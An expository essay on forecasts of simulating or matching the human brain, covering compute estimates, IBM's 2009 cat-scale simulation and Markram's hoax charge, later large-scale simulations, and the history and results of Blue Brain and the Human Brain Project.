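Imitating every neuron exactly might be more than anyone needs. Carlsmith applied the usual method to a graphics chip, the V100, which has 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, but the chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, so someone who didn't know how it worked would overestimate its power 200,000-fold. Similarly, simulating the individual transistors of the 6502, the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, took a computer about a million times as much work as the original chip did.

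Comparisons between brains and chips are weakened by the fact that engineers design transistors so that only whether they are on or off matters. But there is biological evidence that some detail is dispensable. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce a rhythm that drives the muscles, and modellers have reproduced it using neurons without branches. When researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified circuit of this kind, very different settings of the cells and synapses produced nearly the same rhythm. However, Eve Marder, the leading expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that the cells' mechanisms also help the animal change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models fail to reproduce. A model can therefore look adequate because modellers have tested it on only part of what the cells do.

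Neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model of a neuron can leave out. Anthony Zador thinks that point neurons or something similar are enough to describe what a neuron contributes to the brain's computing. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, replied to such arguments that evolution works by adding complexity, and that researchers should study the mechanisms first to learn what can be simplified. Carlsmith had the impression that most computational neuroscientists with a view would side with the simpler models. But scientists prefer simple models partly because they are easier to run and fit to data, so their popularity is weak evidence that they are sufficient.

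### What a larger estimate does to the date

Kurzweil's defenders can answer that even if the critics are right about neurons, exponential growth in computing power means that a requirement *F* times as large delays the hardware by only log₂ *F* doublings. Each doubling takes a year at Kurzweil's rate, while Markram planned on 18 months.

| Requirement multiplied by | Doublings | Delay at one doubling a year | Delay at one every 18 months |
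|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 7 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 13 years | 20 years |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 17 years | 25 years |

If matching the brain takes a hundred times more computation than Kurzweil estimated, then at his rate of progress a $1,000 computer will do it by about 2027 instead of about 2020, still in time for the 2029 forecast. If it takes 10,000 times more, the date moves to 2033, or to 2040 at Markram's rate, and the forecast fails unless someone pays for a much more expensive machine.

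The price of computing mattered as much as the complexity of neurons. According to Carlsmith, a V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³ operations a second. Kurzweil had predicted 2,000 times as much, a difference of eleven doublings. Consumer graphics chips were better value but did not close the gap. Large institutions, however, could already afford far more. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, a project of about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, 20 times Kurzweil's figure. Only the highest estimates were still out of reach, since 2 × 10²¹ operations a second would require 5,000 such machines.

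That answer addresses the processing power a model would need, but not the knowledge needed to build it. To model a neuron in detail, scientists have to measure which channels it has and where they are. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist at Stanford, told Carlsmith that a neuron can have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of channel, and that the technology for measuring such properties had improved very little in 20 years. If those details matter, faster computers won't supply them. This form of the objection is the most damaging to Kurzweil, because his plan began with learning how each type of neuron works.

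### Cotra's forecast and Yudkowsky's objection

Estimates of the brain's computing power were also used in a kind of forecast that did not require anyone to understand the brain. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drew on Carlsmith's analysis to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She asked when developers could afford to train a machine that uses roughly as much computing as a brain. Training takes far more computing than running the finished system. One image-recognition network, for example, took about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but 10¹⁹ to train.

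This improved on Kurzweil's argument in one respect, because he had given no measure of how quickly the software would come. Training turns computing power and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so Cotra could express at least part of the difficulty as a number of operations. Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* that she gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

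Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, calling it "the trick that never works". He argued that a machine need not use computing power the way a brain does, so the amount a brain uses is no guide to how much a machine will need. That depends on the designers' methods, and nobody can tell from the brain when they will find better ones. In a passage that *Bio Anchors* reproduces, he predicted that two years before the end of the world someone would still publish a biological estimate that put human-level AI 30 years away.

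Cotra's defenders answered that she had meant to give a rough latest date, since better methods could only bring it forward. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than she did. In his later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits her with foreseeing in her report that AI would improve as developers used more computing power, but finds that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Her dates now look too late, though they would have been too early if machines had needed to reproduce the full complexity of neurons.

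## The cat-scale simulation of 2009 and the charge of hoax

On 18 November 2009, Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM announced a simulation with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex. Five days later, Henry Markram accused Modha of deceiving the public. They disagreed about how much a simulation's size shows when all its neurons are simple. Several larger simulations have since provided evidence on this.

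### What IBM ran

The group's simulator, C2, ran on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. *The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reports two runs. One had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, connected according to measurements of real cortex and of the thalamus, which passes sensory signals to the cortex. The other had 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses, connected at random with set probabilities. The group took a cat's cortex to have almost a billion neurons and more than six trillion synapses. Later counts were closer to 250 million neurons, so the simulations had more neurons relative to a cat's cortex than IBM thought.

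Memory limited the simulation's size. Synapses outnumbered neurons by thousands to one, so they took up nearly all the memory. Dividing 144 trillion bytes among 9 trillion synapses gives 16 bytes each, which is enough for about four ordinary numbers, such as a synapse's strength and the delay before a signal arrives, but not for a detailed account of its chemistry.

C2 saved time by updating synapses less often than neurons. In *FAQs and Summary*, Modha (2007) explained the method for an earlier simulation on the scale of a rat's cortex. The program recalculated every neuron at every time step, but a synapse only when one of the two cells it joins had fired. The 2009 simulation used steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so if neurons fire once a second, each synapse needs two updates per simulated second instead of 10,000.

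According to Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, the model's point neurons adjusted their firing rate under continued input. The synapses reproduced four types of channel found in the cortex. They also changed strength through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse grows stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weaker if just after.

The researchers stimulated the model with a pattern shaped like the IBM logo and watched the activity spread from layer to layer. Modha warned that the model was not learning the logo. He reported that the activity spread much as it does in real brains, and that the model sometimes alternated between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does. He said the model ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, though elsewhere on the same page he said the largest run was 83 times slower.

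### What IBM claimed

In a press release, IBM (2009) announced the first "near real-time" simulation that "exceeds the scale of a cat cortex". The claim about scale was accurate, but the simulation was not near real-time, since each simulated second took at least 83 seconds to run. IBM also presented the work as progress towards a computer that "simulates and emulates" the brain's abilities for sensation, action and cognition, although the model had none of them.

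Modha was more careful. He wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system. In 2007 he had likewise answered "No" to the question of whether his rat-scale model was a rat brain. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he corrected every journalist who called the new model a cat brain.

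Many headlines dropped the word "scale" from "cat-scale". CRN's headline was *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain*, though the article said the simulation could not replicate an animal's behaviour. The full headline of Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) added "and All of the Cat Brain".

The paper also won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards advances in high-performance computing, especially when applied to science. Berkeley Lab (2009), whose scientists worked with IBM, reported that the team won in the special category, for new techniques that improved performance on a real application. The judges assessed how well the program used a very large computer rather than how closely the model resembled a cat's brain.

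### Markram's letter

In 2005, IBM and Markram's institute in Lausanne agreed to use IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer for brain simulation, and Markram named the project Blue Brain after the company's nickname, Big Blue. The relationship soured when Modha started a competing project at another IBM laboratory. Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, dates Markram's letter to 23 November. Markram addressed it to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, and sent copies to reporters. jbenet (2012) posted the text, with its six numbered points, on GitHub.

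Markram's first complaint was that the simulation used point neurons and so missed "99.999% of the brain". He was right that it used point neurons, which Modha had never hidden, but the percentage is rhetorical because nobody knows how to measure how much of a brain a model includes. Markram also exaggerated when he called the model the simplest equation imaginable, since it included adaptation and several kinds of channel. His own model neurons had branches and detailed ion channels, but he did not show that a simulation needs them to reproduce what a cortex does.

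He then argued that such simulations were trivial and decades old. Modha himself traced them to 1956, when an IBM team simulated 512 neurons. The cat-scale simulation did not set a size record either. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who in 2005 simulated 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses on 27 processors. One simulated second took 50 days. Izhikevich's computers could not hold that many synapses in memory, so his program regenerated the connections as it ran. C2 stored each synapse separately, so its strength could change with experience. IBM's advance was to combine large size with learning synapses and a tolerable speed.

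Markram's third point was that C2 was no advance in software, because existing simulators such as NEST could do the same "this very second". NEST had combined regular updates of neurons with occasional updates of synapses since 2005. But Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University who worked on a rival project, doubted that other simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes. He was also impressed that C2 divided the work evenly among its processors, to within 0.3 percent. NEST ran a slightly larger network in 2013, after its developers reworked how it stored data for very large machines. Markram was therefore right that the method was not new, but he underestimated how hard it would be for others to apply it on that scale.

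In his fourth and fifth points, Markram wrote that the simulation was less complex than an ant's brain and that no qualified neuroscientist would consider it close to a cat's. This was a fair judgement of what the model could do. An ant finds food and its way home, while the model passed waves of activity from layer to layer. But the objection applied more to the headlines than to Modha, who said much the same about his model. The cat label also had some basis beyond the number of neurons, because much of the wiring in the larger run followed statistics from a detailed study of cat cortex.

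Finally, Markram wrote that the work had "nothing to do with reverse engineering". Modha had described his ultimate goal as engineering the mind "by reverse engineering the brain". His group built the simulation from published measurements and assumed equations, and the result did not explain how a cortex solves any problem. Modha wanted to use the simulator to look for principles that would. Markram was right about the result, but the same objection applied to Blue Brain, which also assembled a model from parts.

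The charge of hoax therefore fails against the paper, which accurately described what the group had run. It is stronger against IBM's press release. Markram was not a disinterested judge, and he made bolder promises than IBM did. IEEE Spectrum quotes him as wanting a machine that would talk back to him and search the internet by itself, "like a Pinocchio".

### The missing test of success

Several scientists thought the two projects were too different for one to discredit the other. Massimiliano Versace, a colleague of Chandler's, told IEEE Spectrum that brain simulation needs both neuroscientists and computer scientists, and that Modha was as brilliant in his field as Markram was in his. Modha's work was part of a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop electronics that borrow from the brain. A simplified neuron suited that purpose because a chip could reproduce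 it. Markram wanted to study disorders such as Alzheimer's and autism, which may depend on details that point neurons leave out.

Jim Olds, a neuroscientist who directed the Krasnow Institute at George Mason University, said that neither side could justify its level of detail. Markram had chosen the neuron as the basic unit, but the unit that matters might be the ion channel or the tiny spine on which a synapse sits. Olds argued that modellers cannot tell which unit matters without a theory of how brains produce thought. His argument counts against Markram's confidence as much as Modha's, because a more detailed model can still omit something essential.

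Terry Sejnowski also compared the two models, writing in Scientific American that both resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy far more than the behaviour of a cat. Neither had real senses or control of a body, and both lacked a cerebellum, a spinal cord and an amygdala, which helps produce emotions. He suggested that Modha and Markram compare their models directly to find out how much brain function is lost with simpler neurons. This would have addressed the scientific part of the dispute if the two agreed on which functions to compare.

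They had no such agreed measure. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, argues that Markram's letter "cast doubt on the whole enterprise", including Markram's own part of it. Seung wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and asked how outsiders could know that Markram's model was any better. He credited Markram with more realistic neurons, but thought Blue Brain's lack of a well-defined criterion for success was a potentially fatal flaw. People could eventually test a complete simulation by asking whether it passed for the original, but until then modellers needed some way to tell whether they were making progress.

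IBM's group compared its model with recordings and found matching rhythms and similar delays between a stimulus and the responses of different groups of cells. But many networks produce rhythms, and Jonas and Kording found them even in a video-game chip. A more demanding test would be whether a model predicts living tissue's response to a stimulus that its makers had not used in building it, and does so better than a simpler model.

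Seung also questioned the wiring. Nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so Markram relied on Peters' rule, which assumes that wherever an axon happens to touch a dendrite, a synapse forms with a fixed probability. Researchers had already found exceptions to the rule. Modha's statistical wiring was open to the same objection, and adding more neurons would not resolve it.

### Larger simulations after 2009

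Later simulations have reached and passed the number of neurons in a human brain, though they vary greatly in detail. If size were what mattered, they should have come closer to the behaviour of animals.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | about 10,000 | Point |
| IBM, 2009 (larger run) | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 5,500 | Point |
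| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 260 | Point |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | Point |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | Point |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | about 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Compartmental |

IBM's 2012 simulation had about six times as many neurons as a human brain. The group chose that size to reach 10¹⁴ synapses, a DARPA target based on estimates for the human brain. Wong, Preissl and colleagues ran the simulation on Sequoia, a supercomputer with more than 1.5 million processor cores and 1.5 petabytes of memory (*10¹⁴*, 2012). Simulating half a second of activity took about 13 minutes, which is 1,542 times slower than real time.

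The neurons belonged to a design for a computer chip, TrueNorth, and each had only about 260 synapses, compared with thousands for a neuron in the human cortex. The links between regions followed a map of the macaque monkey's brain, but the links within regions were random. In a post also titled *10¹⁴*, Modha (2012) stated that the group had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. In 2014 the project produced a working chip with a million neurons and 256 million synapses, which was an engineering success but not evidence that anyone understood the cortex better.

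The K computer in Japan ran the network that tested Markram's claim about NEST. DV Hardware, a technology news site, reports that Markus Diesmann and Abigail Morrison led the work, and that 82,944 processors needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. Futurism's *For one second a supercomputer mimicked the human brain* reports that each synapse took up 24 bytes, which is 50% more than in C2. All the synapses together took up 250 terabytes, about a quarter of the memory the whole program used.

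TOP500's *An 83000 processor supercomputer can only match 1 of your brain* described the result as one percent of one second of human brain activity. This repeats the mistake of the cat headlines, because the researchers had connected the neurons at random and were testing the limits of the software and the machine, not trying to learn anything new about the brain.

In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, run on 14,012 graphics processors. The group used scans of a person's brain to set the connections between regions, then adjusted the model until its activity closely matched the slow changes in blood oxygen that scanners record. The researchers also had the model respond to pictures. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had fitted the model to the same kind of signal, and a scanner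 averages over very large numbers of neurons. Many different arrangements of individual cells could produce the same averages.

In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, and Japanese colleagues simulated a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. They favored detail over size, simulating about nine million neurons in 86 connected regions with compartmental models, which had the detail that Markram had demanded. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to simulate. In 2009 IBM had simulated almost 180 times as many neurons on a machine with roughly a thousandth of Fugaku's speed. Allowing for how long each simulation took, each detailed neuron needed tens of thousands of times as much computing as one of IBM's.

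This answers Markram's first complaint but not Seung's. The Allen Institute's researchers hope to use the model to study how seizures spread and how diseases damage circuits, and experiments on mice can test its predictions. However, the simulated cortex does not learn from experience, and it has no body with which to find food or avoid predators.

These simulations show that the number of neurons is a poor measure of progress. Izhikevich wrote of his own simulation that one second of activity could contribute nothing significant to neuroscience, even in a model the size of a human brain. He had run it to learn what a simulation of that size required. But none of the simulations shows that a large network of simple neurons could never think. Even a human cortex would not do much if it were untrained and existed for only half a second. Most of the simulations were untrained and ran for only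 seconds, so they had no opportunity to acquire a skill.

### Modha's hardware threshold

In 2007, Modha estimated that a human-scale simulation would need a computer with 36.8 petaflops and 3.2 petabytes. His rat-scale model of 55 million neurons ran on a machine with 92 teraflops and 8 terabytes, and he multiplied both figures by 400 because the human cortex has about 400 times as many neurons. He called the result a "naïve extrapolation" and a minimum. The rat-scale model took nine seconds to simulate one second when its neurons fired once a second, so a human-scale version on the larger machine would also have run about nine times slower than real time.

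Two years later, he needed a much faster machine. The cat-scale simulation was 4.5 percent of the size of a human cortex, used half a petaflop and ran at 1/83 of real time. The same kind of scaling gives:

**memory:** 144 terabytes ÷ 0.045 = 3.2 petabytes

**speed:** 0.5 petaflops ÷ 0.045 × 83 ≈ 920 petaflops

Modha rounded these up to 4 petabytes and one exaflop (1,000 petaflops). The memory requirement had barely changed, but the required speed had grown about 27-fold. The new model used time steps a tenth as long, and he was now aiming for real time. He gave a date only for this higher figure, predicting that a near real-time simulation on the human scale "may become possible" in 2019. Ganapati's 2010 article gave the lower speed, which made the goal look closer than it did in Modha's latest work.

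Supercomputers passed 36.8 petaflops in 2016, when China's Sunway TaihuLight reached 93, but that machine had only about 1.3 petabytes of memory. Fugaku passed both of the 2007 figures for speed and memory in 2020. The fastest supercomputer in 2019, Summit, reached about 0.15 exaflops, and Frontier in the United States reached the first official exaflop in 2022. Modha's hardware forecast was therefore about three years too early, a small error for a ten-year prediction.

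The simulation took longer to achieve than the hardware. Fudan's network had more neurons than Modha had planned for, because it covered the whole brain and not just the cortex. But it had about a quarter as many synapses as he estimated for the human cortex, and it ran far slower than real time. By late 2025, Diesmann and colleagues were preparing to run a network roughly the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on JUPITER in Germany, Europe's first exascale computer.

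Sejnowski noticed that Modha and Markram, despite their differences, both expected a simulated human brain by about 2019. Modha's date depended mainly on faster machines, which arrived only slightly late. Markram's also depended on finding out what to put into each neuron and how to connect the neurons.

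## The promise of a simulated human brain within ten years

In his July 2009 talk *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram (2009) told the TED conference in Oxford that building a human brain was not impossible. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and he promised that if he succeeded, a hologram would address the conference in 2019. He had been more cautious when his Blue Brain project was new. Boston University's *Mind over matter* quotes him as saying that the work "may not be completed in our lifetime". By 2009 his group had modelled a small piece of rat cortex, and he thought this proved that the method worked and only needed scaling up.

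He gave three reasons for the effort. People need to understand the brain to get along with one another. Scientists cannot experiment on animals forever, and a working model would preserve what they had learned, like a Noah's Ark. Two billion people are affected by mental disorders, which doctors treat with drugs that were not designed from knowledge of the brain's circuits.

### The case for building from the bottom up

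Markram's argument in the talk runs roughly as follows:

1. The human neocortex consists of about a million small modules, called columns.
2. Experimenters can catalogue the cells of a column and discover the rules by which they connect. His laboratory had spent 15 years doing this in rats.
3. A handful of known equations describe how the neurons and synapses behave, so a large enough computer can run a column and eventually a brain.
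4. Researchers can inspect and alter every part of the running model, and so work out how perception and mental illness arise from cells.

In the third step, Markram made the computer sound like the main obstacle. He said each neuron needed the power of one laptop, so his column needed 10,000 laptops, which IBM could pack into a supercomputer the size of a refrigerator. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so it would need 8.6 million times as much computing power, or 23 doublings. Markram planned on one doubling every 18 months. At that rate, 23 doublings take about 35 years, and computing power grows only about a hundredfold in ten. A bigger budget and a slower simulation could close part of the gap, but even the mouse cortex simulated on the Fugaku supercomputer in 2025 had only about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain.

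The fourth step assumes that a faithful simulation will lead to understanding, which many neuroscientists doubted. When Markram's group stimulated the model column, patterns of activity appeared. He called them "electrical objects" and said they held all the information about the stimulus. He proposed to translate them into what the brain perceives, but did not say how to find the translation.

### How Blue Brain built a piece of cortex

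A full account of the method appeared only in October 2015, ten years after the project began. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, described a model of the area of a young rat's cortex that receives touch signals from the hind leg. They worked in five stages:

1. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain from two-week-old rats. They could classify 2,052 of these by shape and traced 1,009 in three dimensions. The cells had 55 shapes and 11 firing patterns, which combined into 207 types.
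2. They built compartmental models with up to 13 kinds of ion channel. A program adjusted the channels until each model fired like the recorded cells.
3. They counted neurons in stained tissue and filled a virtual block to the same density. They repaired branches that the slicing had cut off, and made slightly altered copies of the traced cells to get enough of them.
4. They inferred the connections from the places where branches touched.
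5. They ran the block on a supercomputer, sent it simulated signals from the thalamus, and compared its activity with recordings from tissue and living animals.

The finished block measured 0.29 cubic millimetres and contained about 31,000 neurons, joined by 37 million synapses. A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons.

The fourth stage involved the most guesswork. The block contained some 640 million contacts between axons and dendrites, and if each had been a synapse, almost every cell would have connected to every neighbour within reach. The program therefore removed contacts in three passes. It deleted some at random, then whole connections with too few contacts, and then more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched real tissue. About 6 percent of the contacts remained.

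### Connections inferred from chance contact

Sebastian Seung had criticised this part of the method before the 2015 model appeared. In the book excerpt published by Scientific American, he described wiring a model by Peters' rule, or chance contact, as a risk of "Garbage in, garbage out". If the connections are wrong, the simulation will be wrong even if its models of the neurons are accurate. He suspected that the rule was still accepted only because nobody had mapped enough real wiring to test it. He allowed that Markram could add connectome data later.

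In 2015 Narayanan Kasthuri and colleagues published an electron microscope map of a tiny piece of mouse cortex. Connected pairs of neurons tended to share more synapses than chance contact would produce. Markram and colleagues applied the same analysis to their model and got a similar result, because their second pass had removed connections with few contacts. Their method was therefore better than the simple rule that Seung criticized.

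The model still reproduces only the statistics of the wiring. Experience strengthens some connections and weakens others, so two pieces of cortex with the same averages could store different memories. Markram and colleagues also found a sign that the particular connections matter. When they tested how well single neurons in the model could distinguish two stimuli a fraction of a millimetre apart, the results varied strongly between versions of the block built from different animals' data. They attributed some of the variation to chance differences in local wiring, exaggerated by the edges of the block.

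### What the model reproduced

The model made at least two predictions that later measurements supported. Earlier studies had put the density of neurons at 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too low to account for the number of synapses. The group counted again and found about 109,000. In the simulations, a small change in the calcium around the cells also switched the network between firing in unison and firing irregularly, and new experiments on slices of tissue confirmed this effect.

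The researchers then tried to reproduce findings from living animals without adjusting the model to fit them, a policy they called "zero tweak". In one test they imitated the flick of a rat's whisker with a pulse in 60 fibres from the thalamus. As in real rats, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells generally responded first, but fewer of the model's cells reduced their firing. In another test, the model, like real animals, had both neurons that fired in time with the other neurons and neurons that did not.

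These successes are less impressive than they first appear. The researchers ran all the tests near the switch between the two kinds of firing, and the effects appeared only there. Many of the experimental findings that the model reproduced also came from adult animals, other areas of cortex or other species. Markram and colleagues concluded that the effects must reflect fundamental properties of cortex. But effects that appear in such different circuits probably do not depend much on the details, so reproducing them is weak evidence that the model's details are right. One of the effects, in which inhibition cancels out correlated excitation, had already appeared in a much simpler theoretical model from 2010.

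The simulated block did not alternate between active and quiet states as a sleeping cortex does, perhaps because this requires input from other regions. The model left out glia, electrical synapses, and the chemical messengers that change a network's state. Its synapses did not change with experience, so it could not learn. It also had no task to perform, so the researchers could not test whether it processed touch the way a rat does.

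### A billion euros and a revolt

Long before these results appeared, Markram had won support for a much larger project. In July 2010 the European Commission invited proposals for ten-year "flagship" projects worth €1 billion each, intended partly to help European industry catch up in computing. In January 2013 it chose the Human Brain Project, led by Markram, and a project on graphene. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, a secret jury of 25 experts chose the two from six finalists. The jury included at least one neuroscientist, but the rest came from other fields.

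The project started in October 2013. The following spring, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and language, from the plans for the second phase. This excluded eighteen laboratories. On 7 July 2014, neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*, complaining of an "overly narrow approach" and poor governance. More than 800 people eventually signed. Early signatories included May-Britt and Edvard Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October for their work on how the brain represents location.

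According to BBC News' *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*, the signatories wanted a transparent review by leading neuroscientists from outside the project. If the review could not fix the problems, they wanted the Commission to spend the money on grants to individual researchers instead. They also threatened not to apply for the "partnering projects", which were meant to supply about half of the budget. Markram called the criticism "premature" and compared it to the early opposition to the Human Genome Project.

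Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent, who had both joined the Human Brain Project early, rejected the comparison with the genome project. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014), they pointed out that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mainly technical obstacles. They thought the Human Brain Project was turning into an expensive exercise in managing databases. They suggested that it drop neuroscience, split into separate projects for neuroscience and technology, or restore its experimental work with proper funding and independent oversight.

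The project then submitted to mediation. All but two of the 27 scientists on the mediation committee agreed with the critics on almost every point. One member, Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the open letter, so the committee was not entirely neutral, but its findings on governance concerned matters of fact. Markram belonged to all the advisory boards and also reported to them, and he and other directors had voted on money for their own projects. In February 2015 the board of directors voted to disband the executive committee, and the project later restored cognitive neuroscience. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the mediators also wanted the simulation of the whole brain broken into smaller, better-defined problems.

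### Three objections and Markram's answers

The quarrel over management tends to obscure the scientific objections, which would have applied even if the project had been well run.

Frégnac and Laurent's main complaint was that nobody had formulated any biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. They wrote that feeding a database into simulations without checking the results against hypotheses and experiments "seems, at best, a waste of time and money". Markram and colleagues offered an answer in their 2015 paper by treating the rules used to build the model as hypotheses. If the same rules fail to produce a realistic circuit for another species or region, something in them must be wrong. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a test of how cortex is assembled, but it does not supply a hypothesis about how cortex recognises an object or remembers a place, which is what Frégnac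 and Laurent wanted to know.

Critics also argued that too many of the necessary quantities were unknown. Experimenters had never studied most of the possible kinds of connection between the 55 shapes of cell, so Markram's group had to estimate their properties. Markram replied that biologists do not have to measure everything, because measurements constrain one another. For example, the number of synapses limits how many neurons there can be, which is how his group discovered the error in the published densities. He also argued that if each model neuron responds correctly to new stimuli, mistakes about its channels should not matter much to the network. But very different channels can produce nearly the same activity, as in the crab's stomach. A model neuron can therefore pass such a test with the wrong channels and still respond wrongly to a drug or disease that affects them. This is a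 serious weakness for a project that Markram promoted largely as a way to find treatments.

The 2015 paper partly answers Seung's objection that Blue Brain had no well-defined criterion for success, because Markram and colleagues checked each stage against measurements they had not used to build the model. But these checks show only whether the model resembles brain tissue, not how close it is to doing what a brain does, so they would have been little help in judging how many years away a complete simulated human brain was.

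### What the money produced

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that it received €607 million, including €406 million from the European Union, instead of the promised €1 billion. About 500 scientists took part, and the project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports 3,137 publications.

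The project's best-known product is an atlas of about 200 brain regions, based on postmortem brains. Researchers used it to identify six previously undescribed regions of the prefrontal cortex. Another group built a map of CA1, part of the hippocampus, with about five million neurons and 40 billion synapses. In France, doctors began a trial with 356 epilepsy patients to test whether computer models based on each patient's scans can help surgeons find where seizures start. Those models are much coarser than Markram's because scans cannot show individual neurons. The project also left behind EBRAINS, an online collection of data and simulation tools.

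Scientists disagreed about whether this was worth the money. Frégnac, who had remained a member, said in 2023, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who left after signing the open letter, thought a ten-year project should have produced a conceptual breakthrough. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, defended the emphasis on gathering data and called EBRAINS a valuable tool. A panel of independent experts concluded that the project had significantly advanced neuroscience, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, which singles out the atlases, the simulation tools and the work on brain-like computer chips. None of this praise depends on the original goal of simulating a whole human brain.

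Blue Brain, which the Swiss government funded separately, continued under Markram until the end of 2024. By then its stated aim was a model of a mouse brain. A film-maker who visited the group for ten years wrote in Labocine's *Director's Notes* that its members had "gradually moved the goalposts" to humbler aims. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes detailed models of most parts of the mouse brain and simplified models of less understood areas, along with models of parts of rat and human brains.

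Members of the Blue Brain Project have continued to publish. Romani, Antonietti and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus*, modelled the whole of a rat's CA1. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, extended the 2015 block to a much larger area of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons. A companion paper describes experiments on this larger model. The project's *Press Resources* gives a final total of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses.

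| Blue Brain model | Neurons | A human brain has |
|---|---|---|
| Rat column, 2009 | 10,000 | 8.6 million times as many |
| Rat cortex, 2015 | 31,000 | 2.8 million times as many |
| Rat cortex, 2026 | 4.2 million | 20,000 times as many |
| Final total, 2024 | 70 million | 1,200 times as many |

The growth is impressive, and the last row roughly matches the number of neurons in a mouse's brain. The software also took considerable work. The Blue Brain Project says its algorithms run to more than 18 million lines of code, while Kurzweil allowed one million for the design of a human brain. The figures aren't directly comparable, because much of Blue Brain's code reads scientific papers, organises data and runs supercomputers. But the gap suggests that a short description of the brain can leave a lot of work to the people building one.

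### Why the date failed

Markram's ten years ended in 2019. By then he had already moved the date to about 2023, because in the first year of the Human Brain Project he again said that a simulation of the human brain at the level of cells was possible within a decade.

Few people knew the neurons of the cortex better than Markram, who in the 1990s had pioneered experiments on how the timing of spikes changes a synapse. That knowledge did not help him judge how long it would take to learn everything else, and he gave an earlier date than Kurzweil, who had no such expertise. A neuroscientist's confidence is therefore not enough to support an early date, and many of Markram's colleagues told him so at the time. Eilon Vaadia, who directed a brain research centre in Jerusalem, told Scientific American, "None of us believe that what he's promised can be done." Writing about the talk for The NESS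 (2009), Novella hoped that Markram was right but thought it very difficult to say how far away such milestones were.

Promising bold dates also helped win funding. Christoph Ebell, who took over as the project's executive director, described meetings in which someone would ask for a more exciting text and then everyone, including the scientists, would repeat the bigger promise. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that the project would have won its money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". The competition for funding helps explain why the promise survived so much criticism, but it cannot explain the original promise, because Markram gave his talk a year before the Commission's call for proposals.

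The missed date is weaker evidence about whether a brain can be simulated. The Human Brain Project received about 60 percent of the money it expected and changed its aims after less than two years, so it never fully tested Markram's plan. Blue Brain is a better test, because Markram kept control of it for almost two decades. It showed that a large team can assemble detailed models of rodent cortex from incomplete data, and that some of the models' predictions hold up. Measurements were hard to obtain for the rest of the brain, and hardest for human brains, because surgeons can remove living tissue only when a patient needs an operation. Even for the mouse, Blue Brain had to combine data from many animals, so its model represents an average mouse. The group states that the model is not an exact copy of any particular brain.

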